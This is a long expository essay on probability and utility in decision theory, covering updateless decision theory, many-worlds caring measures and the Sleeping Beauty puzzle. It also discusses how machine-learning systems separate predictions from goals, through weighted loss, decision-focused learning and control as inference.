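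Demski thinks this is closer to how people reason, because people can compare two events fairly easily but find it almost impossible to compare two descriptions of the entire world. He also argues that an agent may be able to calculate the desirability of events even if it can't calculate a utility for every complete history.

His example is a version of the *procrastination paradox*. You can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, however long you wait, but never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you push the button and a 0 for every other day. A computer program that reads the string can output 10 as soon as it finds a 1. But however many zeros it has read, the next digit might be a 1, so it can never safely output −10, and no program can calculate this utility for every history.

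The expected utility is easy to calculate if your beliefs are simple enough. Suppose you give a probability of 1/4 to pushing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing it. After n days without a push, the probability that you ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ):

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
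| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

Pushing the button now is worth 10, so you should do it immediately. You can work this out without reading an endless history.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that this works only because the beliefs are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite series of days by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops. This is *Chaitin's constant*, and no program can calculate it to arbitrary precision. So no program can calculate the agent's expected utility that precisely either, even though the agent's beliefs about each day can be calculated.

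Kosoy also doubts that we need utility functions like this, which can leave an agent with no best plan. If pushing the button were worth slightly more each day the agent waited, waiting one more day would always be better, but waiting forever would be worst. Demski answers that he doesn't want to rule out preferences that some people may have. Where there is no best plan, he would settle for a limit on how far the agent falls short, measured by people's own evaluations.

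Demski also argues that an agent would need to know the basic physics of its world to have a utility function over complete histories. If histories list the positions of particles, someone who cares about people must work out which arrangements of particles are people, and must do so again whenever their theory of physics changes. Kosoy replies that we can define utility over histories that are already described in terms of people, and let the agent learn the physics separately. She adds that Jeffrey's theory doesn't specify what language the agent should use to describe events or how it should revise their desirabilities as it learns.

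I think Kosoy is right that none of this rules out utility functions over complete histories, and Demski has conceded that his argument offers an alternative to only one view of them. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that an agent can have mutually consistent probabilities and desirabilities for the events it can consider without assigning a utility to any complete history.

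## Probability as a measure of how much one cares about a world

Joyce and Jaynes would settle the traveller's probabilities by appealing to her opinion about which world she is in. Wei Dai asked what such an opinion could be about when the possibilities are whole worlds and the agent has not observed anything yet. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), he treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds and considers four readings of the weights:

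- *Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.* This is the usual view. But we know nothing about any process that made one world real, so we have nothing to base the weights on. Most possible worlds are also lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive.
- *All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.* Before observing anything, the agent has no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal. If there are infinitely many worlds, equal weights add up to zero or infinity, never to 1.
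- *Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights say how real each one is.* Some people call this "reality fluid". We know nothing about what determines how much of it each world gets.
- *All possible worlds are real, and the weights say how much the agent cares about each one.*

The fourth reading is possible because expected utility theory multiplies every probability by a utility. The home robot's 0.02 for fire could be a degree of belief in a fire or a degree of concern for worlds with a fire in them, and multiplying it by the utility gives the same product either way.

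Wei Dai objects to the other readings mainly because they make the weights arbitrary. An agent's weights before it observes anything should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. A popular choice is to imagine that a computer generated the world by running a random program, so that worlds with shorter programs get more weight. But a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another, so the weights depend on which language someone chooses.

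Evolution may have built sensible weights into our genes, but Wei Dai replies that we can trust those weights only if evolution works roughly like learning from evidence, in which case evolution needs starting weights too. He leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but he admits that this may only add another hard problem to those we already have about values.

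### World-programs and policies

The caring reading fits what is now called *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in the same year. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post "Towards a New Decision Theory" to 13 August 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then chooses the best action. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an updateless agent instead uses the beliefs it started with to choose the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation.

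McAllister gives a formal version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. We start with a list of computer programs P₁, P₂, …, each of which we can think of as generating a world. An *execution history* Eᵢ is a record of what happens when Pᵢ runs. A *vector* of histories, E = (E₁, E₂, …), contains one history for each program, and the utility function U assigns a number to each whole vector.

The agent's algorithm can appear in several programs, and it follows the same policy f wherever it appears. The agent may not know exactly how the programs will run, so it also has a "mathematical intuition" M(f, E), which is the probability that the programs would have the histories in E if it followed f. The value of a policy is then

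EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the vectors. The agent finds the best f and does whatever f prescribes for its actual observation.

In an earlier version of the theory, the agent chose its response to each observation separately. Suppose two copies of a robot see different serial numbers and must guard different doors. If each chooses separately, they may both go to the same door. A policy such as "odd numbers left, even numbers right" solves the problem.

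The formula contains no probability that a particular program is the real one. It still contains beliefs, because M is about what the programs will do, and running them could show that the agent was wrong. So the caring reading replaces the weights on worlds but not every probability.

### Two programs with separate weights

Suppose that what the agent wants to happen in one program never depends on what happens in the others, even when it compares gambles over vectors. We can then write

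U(E) = w₁ × u₁(E₁) + w₂ × u₂(E₂) + …,

with a utility function for each program and positive weights that add up to 1. These weights play the role of probabilities.

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, also from 2009, gives us an example. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Let one program contain the heads world and the other the tails world, and suppose that utility equals dollars and each program has a weight of ½:

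| Policy | Heads program | Tails program | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because it now gives tails a probability of zero and expects paying to do nothing but lose it $100. Paying is easier to understand if probability measures how much one cares about a world, because the tails program is running too, and seeing heads is no reason to stop caring about the people in it. Paying is best as long as the tails program has more than 1/101 of the total weight.

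As with state-dependent utility, we could raise a program's weight and scale down its utilities in proportion without changing any choice. If the weights are beliefs, this leaves us unsure what the agent believes. This matters less if they are degrees of care, because the weight and the utilities then both describe what the agent wants, and we already know their product.

### Two programs without separate weights

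Now suppose that each of two programs contains a population of whales, and the agent wants whales to survive in at least one of them:

| | Whales survive in P₂ | Whales die out in P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Whales survive in P₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Whales die out in P₁ | 1 | 0 |

Saving the whales in P₁ adds nothing in the first column and 1 in the second. No utility for P₁ alone can give both results, so we need a utility for the whole vector.

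This affects which policy is best. Suppose one policy saves only the whales in P₁ and another saves only those in P₂. A third uses an unknown digit of pi to decide whether to save both populations or neither, with an even chance of each. If we gave the programs separate weights and counted each surviving population as 1, the first two policies would be worth w₁ and w₂, and the third would be worth ½. Since w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the first two policies couldn't both be better than the third. But this agent values each of the first two at 1 and the third at ½, so it prefers both of them to the third.

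The agent still satisfies the independence axiom when it is unsure about the digit of pi, because it weights the utility of each vector by that vector's probability. But it can't add separate values for the two worlds.

The most direct argument for adding utilities across possible histories is that only one of them will happen. If all possible worlds are real, that argument is not available on the caring reading. An agent could still choose to care about each world separately, but it would need another reason to do so.

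### Greaves's caring measure

Philosophers of physics have developed a similar view of quantum mechanics. When someone measures a particle's spin, the result can be up or down. The theory assigns each result a number called its *amplitude*, and by the *Born rule*, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. According to the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation, both results happen, in different branches of the universe, and each branch contains a successor of the person who made the measurement.

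Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, considers an observer, Alice, who accepts this interpretation and knows the particle's initial state. Alice knows that she will see spin up and that she will see spin down, so she has nothing to be uncertain about, and it is hard to see what a probability could mean for her. Greaves proposes that the squared amplitudes are a *caring measure*, meaning that they determine how much Alice should care about each of her successors.

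In one of Greaves's examples, you must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. If olives, nothing and chocolate have utilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the spin-down branch has weight w, then signing is worth w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so you should sign if w is above ½. You know what will happen to both successors, and you sign because you care more about the one who gets chocolate.

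Greaves rejects the argument that you should care about all your successors equally because they are all equally real. She replies that there is no definite number of branches. Branches form gradually and have no sharp boundaries, and slightly different ways of dividing up the universe give very different numbers of branches with olives in them, but almost the same total weight for those branches.

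The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that any rational agent must use the Born weights. Their proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind how a device makes a measurement, as long as the payoffs are the same. Greaves objects that someone who cares about the number of successors could mind which device is used, because one may produce more branches than another. She therefore accepts the Born weights as a basic principle of rationality. She compares this to self-interest. If someone asks why you should care about the future person who has the right causal connections to you, you can only reply that this is what self-interest is.

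Greaves's weights come from physics, whereas Wei Dai's agent has to supply its own. But in both views, the agent uses the weights to divide its concern among things that all exist.

### Price's objection

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that if all the branches are real, choosing between them is a problem of fairness. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose his left leg too. Accepting seems reasonable. He then learns that the clinic will copy his whole one-legged body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price finds this much worse, even if the other ward is in a branch with a very low weight.

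He can ignore the unlucky patient in the ordinary case because that patient probably won't exist, but in the branching case the patient certainly will. Price argues that pain in a low-weight branch is still real pain, and that Greaves needs to explain why it should matter less.

Wallace replies in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) that someone with Price's concerns can give terrible outcomes a much lower utility, so that expected utility usually favours the more equal option. If Price refuses to accept a terrible outcome in any branch, however small its weight, he violates the continuity axiom. For example, he would prefer two legs to one, but would choose one leg in every branch over two legs in nearly every branch and an agonizing death in the rest.

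For Price, the usual defence of continuity is inconclusive. The defence is that people will cross a street to pick up ten dollars despite a small risk of death, but they do so expecting that the accident won't happen. Someone who believed that it would happen in some branch might reasonably stay on the pavement.

Changing the utilities also can't capture every concern about fairness. In another of Price's examples, a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people prefer the first option because it is fair, even though nobody is worse off under the second. If the seven children were in seven branches, this preference would depend on how the branches compare. We could represent it with a utility for the whole set of branches, as we did with the whales.

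*One world versus many* (2009) describes other ways to care about branches. A "Price-Rawlsian" cares mainly about the least satisfied future self, and a "future self elitist" cares mainly that the best possible version exists somewhere. Neither is mistaken about the physics, but if these are their only concerns, the first will never sign the form with the olives and the second always will, whatever the weights.

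### Preferences without existence

In *Preferences without Existence* (2014), the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant imagines a multiverse that includes every mathematical structure, in which no part exists more or is more likely than any other. An agent instead has a function that measures how much it cares about different parts. This goes further than Wei Dai's fourth reading, on which all possible worlds are real, because for Garrabrant the question of what physically exists has no meaning.

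In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that the multiverse might be too large for any such function to cover. Garrabrant replied that his mind is finite and he can only consider finite pieces of the multiverse. This limit didn't seem arbitrary to him because it was a fact about him, though it would have if it applied to a probability function built into the universe.

We seem to care about things that can't exist. Suppose you would pay a penny to save your family if some distant digit of pi is even, and another penny to save them if it is odd. You care about both cases, although one is mathematically impossible. This example doesn't settle whether probability measures belief or how much one cares. Someone who treats probability as belief would also pay both pennies, because they don't know which case is impossible and can give each a probability of ½.

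### Is probability the wrong concept?

Matolcsi (2026) argues in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that no definition of probability works for every question. He finds it appealing to say that probabilities are subjective. But if a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, the friend seems to be wrong, not just to have different tastes.

A formal rule that favours short programs may not explain the mistake, because "the usual laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door" is a short program in some programming languages. Defenders of the rule reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Matolcsi answers that he has to decide now, with limited evidence, whether to open the door.

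We could instead define probabilities by betting odds. Bets for money have the problem of state-dependent utility, since ten dollars is worth little during hyperinflation. Bets on experiences have a different problem, which Matolcsi illustrates with the *Sleeping Beauty* puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they make her forget it. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

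Suppose that at each waking she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with an independent chance p. Her probability for heads is the p at which she is indifferent. If two chocolates that she forgets are twice as good as one, choosing heads is worth ½ and choosing the independent chance is worth ½ × p + ½ × 2p. These are equal when p is ⅓. If repeating the same forgotten experience adds nothing, she only cares about getting at least one chocolate, so she is indifferent when

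½ = ½ × p + ½ × [1 − (1 − p)²].

The solution is about 0.382. So her "probability" depends on how much she values repeated experiences.

A better prize might be the creation of a happy planet so far away that nothing on Earth affects its value. This works for bets on rain or hyperinflation. But for a bet on whether we live in a simulation, we have to ask whether the planet would be inside it. For a bet on how many alien civilizations exist, another happy planet might matter less in a universe that already has many.

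Matolcsi therefore uses probabilities for everyday questions but refuses to give them for questions about simulations, where he instead asks what decision depends on the answer. His examples show that betting odds can't define probability when the value of every available prize depends on the hypothesis, but not that people have no beliefs about such hypotheses. Joyce, for example, holds that beliefs have their own standards and needn't come from preferences.

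### Are weights of care arbitrary?

If nothing makes one set of weights correct, people can choose whatever weights they like. In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price describes a character called Heretic who gives the two results of a measurement weights of ⅓ and ⅔, even though each has a Born weight of ½. Price argues that we can't call her irrational without already assuming the Born rule.

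The best reply to the objection that these weights are arbitrary is that utilities are arbitrary in the same way. We don't ask someone to prove that swimming is better than hiking before we let them maximize expected utility. In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a defender of the caring reading adds that choosing weights becomes a task for moral philosophy, as choosing utilities already is.

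Some familiar weights look strange if they measure how much one cares about a world. If each extra bit in a world's program halves its weight, a world whose program is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. That is reasonable as a belief about which laws of nature are true, but much less reasonable as an attitude to people who are just as real as we are. Some inequality is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights that add up to 1 can't all be equal, and nearly all of them must be tiny. But this doesn't explain why we should care less about people with complicated laws of physics.

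### Can evidence correct what we care about?

When the robot checks the kitchen and finds no fire, it should become less confident that there is one, but it seems odd to say it should care less about fires. An updateless agent can keep caring about fires as much as before, because its policy already includes a response to each observation.

Suppose the worlds a robot might be in have these total weights:

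| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Detector shows smoke | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| Detector shows nothing | 0.002 | 0.931 |

As before, waking the household is better by 900 if there is a fire and worse by 5 if there isn't. The robot's response to the detector showing smoke affects only the worlds in the first row. There, waking people gains 0.018 × 900 = 16.2 and loses 0.049 × 5 = 0.245, so the robot should wake them. When the detector shows nothing, waking people gains 1.8 and loses 4.655, so it should stay silent.

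A robot that updated its beliefs would do the same. Its probability of fire would be 27% after smoke, which is above the threshold of 0.55%, and 0.21% otherwise, which is below it. So the first robot's actions depend on the evidence even though its weights never change. The two robots can act differently only when the response to one observation affects worlds where the robot observes something else, as in the counterfactual mugging.

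A harder question is how evidence could show that the weights are right. Price describes someone who uses a quantum coin-tosser and sees heads. If this person accepts the Everett interpretation, they conclude that tails occurred in another branch, as they already knew it would. However often they repeat the experiment, they learn nothing about the weights from the results.

Greaves argues that an agent with a caring measure can learn from the results in the usual way, because the measure determines which bets he accepts. If he revised his confidence in a theory by some other rule, he would accept a series of bets that could leave him worse off in every branch. She concedes that the argument doesn't work against someone who never changes his mind about the theory. Price also finds the argument circular, since it assumes that the agent already has weights to bet with.

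Ordinary beliefs have part of this problem too. We can use evidence to revise our starting probabilities, but not to choose them. The caring reading is no worse in that respect, but under it, starting weights can't be accurate or inaccurate about which world is real.

### Why not care only about the good worlds?

One critic of Wei Dai's view asked why anyone should care about worlds that go badly. The critic argued that if there is no fact about which world is real, you could care only about the worlds where everything turns out as you like. There are infinitely many of them, so your preferences would already be satisfied.

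The reply is that an agent judges a change in what it cares about by what it cares about now. Suppose the first robot, which gives fire a weight of 0.02, could stop caring about worlds with a fire. It would then stay silent. By its present weights, silence is worth −20 and waking the household is worth −6.9, so it has a good reason not to change. For the same reason, someone who wants to end poverty wouldn't take a pill that made them indifferent to it.

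Wei Dai also asked the critic to imagine a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, and whether he would then spend all his money on lottery tickets because he wins in some of them. If not, Dai suggested, he may already care more about simple worlds, in which the lottery works as usual. The critic agreed this was a good point, but still thought there was a question about what he would experience. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger, and took its failure as evidence that he doesn't live in a world where wishing works.

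That evidence doesn't settle the question, because in some possible worlds wishes have always failed so far but start coming true tomorrow. To expect wishes to keep failing, he has to give those worlds little weight, whether the weight represents how likely he thinks they are or how much he cares about them.

The reply works for agents who already care about bad worlds, but not for a robot that never gave fire any weight. If there is a fire, the household is in the same danger whether probability measures likelihood or caring. If it measures likelihood, we can say that the robot was wrong about the world, but if it measures caring and the robot calculated correctly, we can only say that the robot didn't care about the world we are in.

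## Keeping prediction and goals apart in machine learning

An updateless agent can treat its weights on possible worlds as part of what it wants, and Jeffrey's theory lets us mix probability with utility without changing any preferences. People who build working systems still have practical reasons to keep predictions and goals in separate parts.

One reason to keep prediction and goals apart is that new evidence then changes only the predictions. When Eve learned that the journal hadn't rejected her paper, we rescaled both of her measures, P and Q. If she had stored P and her utilities instead, she would have rescaled only P. A comment on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* tentatively suggests that preferences divide into probability and utility because this halves the work of updating.

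The same comment suggests that beliefs are easier to share when they are kept separate from goals. If two agents start from the same prior probabilities and trust each other, one can pass on its conclusions without the evidence behind them. Suppose a neighbour's robot detects smoke in a shared wall. If your robot learns only that the neighbours are awake, it can't tell whether a fire was likely or the neighbours had a lot at stake. Your robot would do better to receive the estimated probability of a fire, say 2%, which it can combine with your own household's utilities.

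One forecast can also serve people with different goals. For the household, a fire probability of 2% is well above the threshold for waking everyone. A hotel with the same 900 units at stake in a fire might lose 50 from a false alarm, where the household loses 5. That puts the hotel's threshold at 50/950, or 5.3%, so at 2% it should not sound the alarm. If false alarms later bother the household more, it can raise the loss it assigns to them without retraining the fire detector.

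### Weighting errors in training

Many designers put some of the goal into the predictor anyway. Suppose a model uses a chest X-ray to estimate the probability that a patient has pneumonia. Designers usually train such a model with *log loss*, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If 5% of a group of similar X-rays show pneumonia, the model gets the lowest average loss on that group by giving each one a probability of 5%.

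Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so a designer might multiply the loss on positive cases by ten. If the true probability is q and the model reports p, its average loss is then

−10 × q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p/(1 − p) = 10 × q/(1 − q), so the best report has ten times the true odds. If the true probability is 5%, the true odds are 1:19 and the best report has odds of 10:19, which is a probability of 10/29, or 34.5%.

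| True probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 90.9% |

This works well for a doctor who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. She should treat a patient if the true probability is above 1/11, or 9.1%, which is exactly when the model's output is above 50%. But a doctor using the model for a milder illness might think a missed case is only four times as bad as a false alarm, so he should treat patients above 20%. If he takes the 34.5% as the true probability, he will treat, with an expected loss of 0.95, when the expected loss from doing nothing would have been 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

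The weighted report involves the same trade between probability and utility that made Mr Smith's bets hard to interpret. But a user who knows the multiplier can divide the odds by ten and recover the 5%. So if the model learns perfectly, the two ways of training lead to the same decisions. If the model is imperfect, weighting may do harm, depending on how it affects what the model learns.

### What weighting does to learning

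Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In most of their tests they counted errors on one class 99 times as heavily as errors on any other. They trained some models with these weights and others without, then adjusted the unweighted models' probabilities with the formula above, using 99 in place of ten. They scored both groups on the weighted loss, the measure used to train the first group, and repeated each training run five times.

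| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (fluid or other matter in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in every test, and its worst run beat the best run with weighted training in every test except infiltration. The effect on final decisions was smaller, because a better probability helps only if it moves a case across the threshold between two decisions. When Autor and colleagues scored the models on the weighted value of their correct classifications, the pneumonia score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but the scores for enlarged hearts and infiltration didn't change.

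The paper attributes the result to what the weighted loss rewards a model for learning. With a weight of 99, the best report is 99% when the true probability is 50%, and 99.9% when it is 90%. These reports are almost the same, so the model gains little by learning to tell the two kinds of X-ray apart. Without weights, the best reports would be 50% and 90%, and the model would gain much more by learning the difference.

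The paper acknowledges a limit to this explanation. At very low probabilities, the weighted loss rewards learning more than the unweighted loss does. Under the weighted loss, the best report is 9% when the true probability is 0.1%, and 50% when it is 1%. If missing a disease is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat patients whose probability of disease is above 1%, so this is the distinction she most needs. The theory therefore doesn't imply that weighting always hurts, but the experiments show that it did hurt in these tasks, where the weights were very unequal.

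### A theorem for deciding afterwards

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives conditions under which training without preferences is at least as good for every user who maximizes expected utility. The theorem, from January 2026, concerns predictions of a single yes-or-no outcome and makes these assumptions:

- Training acts as if it chose a spread of probabilities for different cases, to minimize the average loss plus a cost of learning. The cost stands for limits such as too little data or too small a model.
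- Building preferences into the loss makes extra information less valuable to the training process.
- One of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other. More exactly, its probabilities are a more spread-out version of the other's, with the same average.
- Users can work out and apply the best decision rule at no cost.

Under the first three assumptions, building preferences into the model pulls its probabilities towards their average. This can never help a user who chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Each act's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and taking the highest line at each point gives a curve that bends upwards. The user therefore does at least as well on average with spread-out probabilities as with ones closer together.

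For example, suppose half of all patients have a 5% chance of pneumonia and half have a 25% chance. The doctor who counts a missed case as four times as bad as treating a healthy patient treats only the second group, for an average loss of ½ × 0.05 × 4 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.475. Now suppose a less informative model mixes the two groups and gives half the patients 11% and half 19%. Both figures are below his threshold of 20%, so he treats nobody, and his average loss rises to 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. He can't repair this by moving his threshold, because no threshold separates the original groups.

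The second assumption is easy to break. Gans shows that for log loss it holds only if neither weight is above 1, so it holds for weights of 1 and 0.1 but fails for weights of 10 and 1. The two pairs have the same ratio and the same best reports, and differ only in how large the loss is compared with the cost of learning. With weights of 10 and 1, extra information reduces the loss by more than it would without weights, and by the same argument, weighted training is then better. Autor and colleagues dealt with this by scaling their weights so that predicting from class frequencies alone would give the same loss with or without them.

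The assumption about users can fail too. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode them with their own less accurate judgments. If people find probabilities hard to use, a cruder tool with preferences built in can be better, provided the effort it saves outweighs the information it loses. A designer may be able to avoid this choice by training the model without preferences and then showing the user a recommendation or a few risk levels.

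### Training on the cost of decisions

The third assumption, that one model is more informative than the other, fails when a model has to choose what to learn. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of X-ray, with a 1%, 3%, 40% and 90% chance of pneumonia, and a very small model can only sort them into two piles. It reports the average probability for each pile. The costs below are totals for one X-ray of each kind, with a false alarm costing 1:

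| Piles | Reported probabilities | Cost if a missed case costs 40 | Cost if a missed case costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3%; 40% and 90% | 2% and 65% | 2.30 | 0.74 |
| 1%; 3%, 40% and 90% | 1% and 44% | 2.07 | 1.34 |

Ordinary log loss is lower for the first way of sorting, which is better for the second user. The first user should treat anyone above 2.4%, so she wants the model to separate 1% from 3%. Neither model is more informative, because each separates people whom the other groups together. Log loss is lower for the first way of sorting even with 40-to-1 weights. We have to train on the losses that result from the first user's decisions to get the second way of sorting.

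In *decision-focused learning*, a program uses a model's predictions to choose a decision, and training minimizes the *regret*, which is the cost of that decision minus the cost of the best one in hindsight. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a measurement x of travel conditions, which runs from 0 to 8. The straight line that best fits the costs leads a driver to switch routes at x = 4, but the driver should switch at around x = 1. A line that fits the costs much worse leads the driver to switch at the right point.

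*PolyStepOR* (2026) describes how a large prediction error may leave the decision unchanged, while a small one near the point where the decision changes can cause large regret. This also makes training difficult. Neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce the loss, but most small changes to a prediction don't alter the decision, so regret can't be used to tell which changes would help. Researchers therefore usually train on a smoother substitute for regret. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that filtering out the part of the error that doesn't affect the decision turns the direction that reduces squared error into the one that reduces regret.

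This filtering explains when the method helps and when it doesn't. According to Liu, decision-focused learning can do better when the model is too simple to represent the truth, like a straight line fitted to a curve. If the model can represent the truth, the method can learn more slowly because it discards useful information. With enough data, a flexible model that predicts well also leads to good decisions, and someone with different goals can still use it.

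A model trained on decisions can absorb a user's attitude to risk as well as their costs. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a predictor to reduce its average regret in the worst cases rather than across all cases. This builds risk aversion into the predictions, and a user who doesn't share it has no simple way to take it out.

### Control as inference

Another approach, *control as inference*, deliberately merges prediction and goals. It replaces the question of what an agent should do with the question of what the agent probably did, given that everything went well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this is attractive because every new method for approximate inference becomes a possible method for choosing actions.

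Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to each step, which we can call success, and sets its probability to

P(success) = e^reward.

A probability can't be above 1, so the rewards must not be above zero. If they are, we can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them, which makes no difference to the results below. The reason for the exponential is that rewards add up over time while the probabilities of separate successes multiply. Since e^a × e^b = e^(a + b), the probability of success at every step depends only on the total reward. If we then condition on success at every step, the probability of a history becomes proportional to

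P(history) × e^(total reward).

When nothing is left to chance, this works as intended, and the history with the highest total reward becomes the most probable. But suppose an agent can choose a safe act that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing:

| | Expected reward | Average of e^reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1 | e¹ = 2.7 |
| Gamble | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁰ = 221 |

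If both acts were equally likely to begin with, conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 221/(221 + 2.7), or 98.8%. An agent that chooses with these probabilities will nearly always gamble, although the safe act has ten times the expected reward.

The agent overestimates its chance of winning the gamble. If it gambled and succeeded, it almost certainly won, so conditioning on success raises the probability of winning from 1% to 99.6%. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes this as a bias towards histories in which chance events happen to bring about the goal. Levine compares it to assuming that the agent can partly control the world's dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

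A rule that ranks acts by the average of e^reward satisfies the independence axiom, because it maximizes expected utility with e^(total reward) as the utility. But that utility makes an agent extremely fond of risk, and the designer wanted the utility to be the total reward itself. For a single step, we could have avoided the problem by making the probability of success proportional to the reward, say a tenth of it. The safe act would then succeed with probability 10% and the gamble with probability 1%, which is the right order. The proof from the independence axiom turned utilities into chances of the best outcome in the same way. But these probabilities would still multiply from one step to the next, when the rewards should add. With the exponential, multiplying the steps does add their rewards, but the agent then averages e^(total reward) across possible histories instead of the total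 reward.

### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to let conditioning change the agent's choices but not the world. We keep the true probabilities for the starting state and for every transition, and look for the policy whose histories come closest to the ones that conditioning produced. (The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard way to say how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The best policy then maximizes

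expected total reward + entropy of the policy's choices.

*Entropy* measures how random the choices are. The value of an action is its reward plus the ordinary expected value of the next state, as in the Bellman equation, so a small chance of a huge reward no longer dominates. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^value. In the example, the safe act has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.1, so the agent chooses the safe act with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1.11), or 71%.

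The agent still gambles 29% of the time because the entropy term rewards variety. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, it takes the safe option more than 99.9% of the time. The scale of the rewards therefore affects this agent's behaviour, whereas an ordinary expected-utility agent acts the same whatever unit we use for utility.

Levine concedes that the repair is somewhat unsatisfying, because it departs from simple conditioning, which was the point of the approach. Other methods also keep the agent from counting on luck. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers whole policies instead of histories and doesn't need the success variables. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes exponential weighting from conditioning on successes that an agent has actually had. If success is a real event, such as winning a game, its probability given an act is what we want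 to maximize, and no exponential is involved.

The same exponential appears in the training of language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a reward model on people's judgments of which answers are better, then adjust the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. Gans shows that the ideal adjustment multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, with rewards of 0 and 3. With λ at 1, the second answer's probability rises to 0.1 × 20.1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 20.1), or 69%. Nothing outside the model's control happens between choosing an answer and giving it, so the problem of lucky gambles doesn't arise.

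The result combines how common an answer was with how much people liked it. Gans argues that this is an improvement if the reward is right and users' goals stay the same. If goals vary, it can be better to keep the original model, generate several answers and choose among them for each user, although that takes more computation every time.

### Preferences as a prior

*Active inference*, which began in computational neuroscience as a theory of how the brain works, describes goals as a kind of expectation. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a probability distribution over the agent's future observations encodes its preferences, and the agent needs no explicit reward function. For example, a heating system might have a "prior" that gives a 90% probability to a warm room and 10% to a cold one. It then looks for actions that make its observations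 fit this prior.

Whether this approach loses anything is disputed, but it can express goals without loss. The logarithm of a preferred probability can serve as a reward, so here a warm room is worth log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2 units, more than a cold one. Conversely, a designer who starts with a reward can use preferred probabilities proportional to e^reward.

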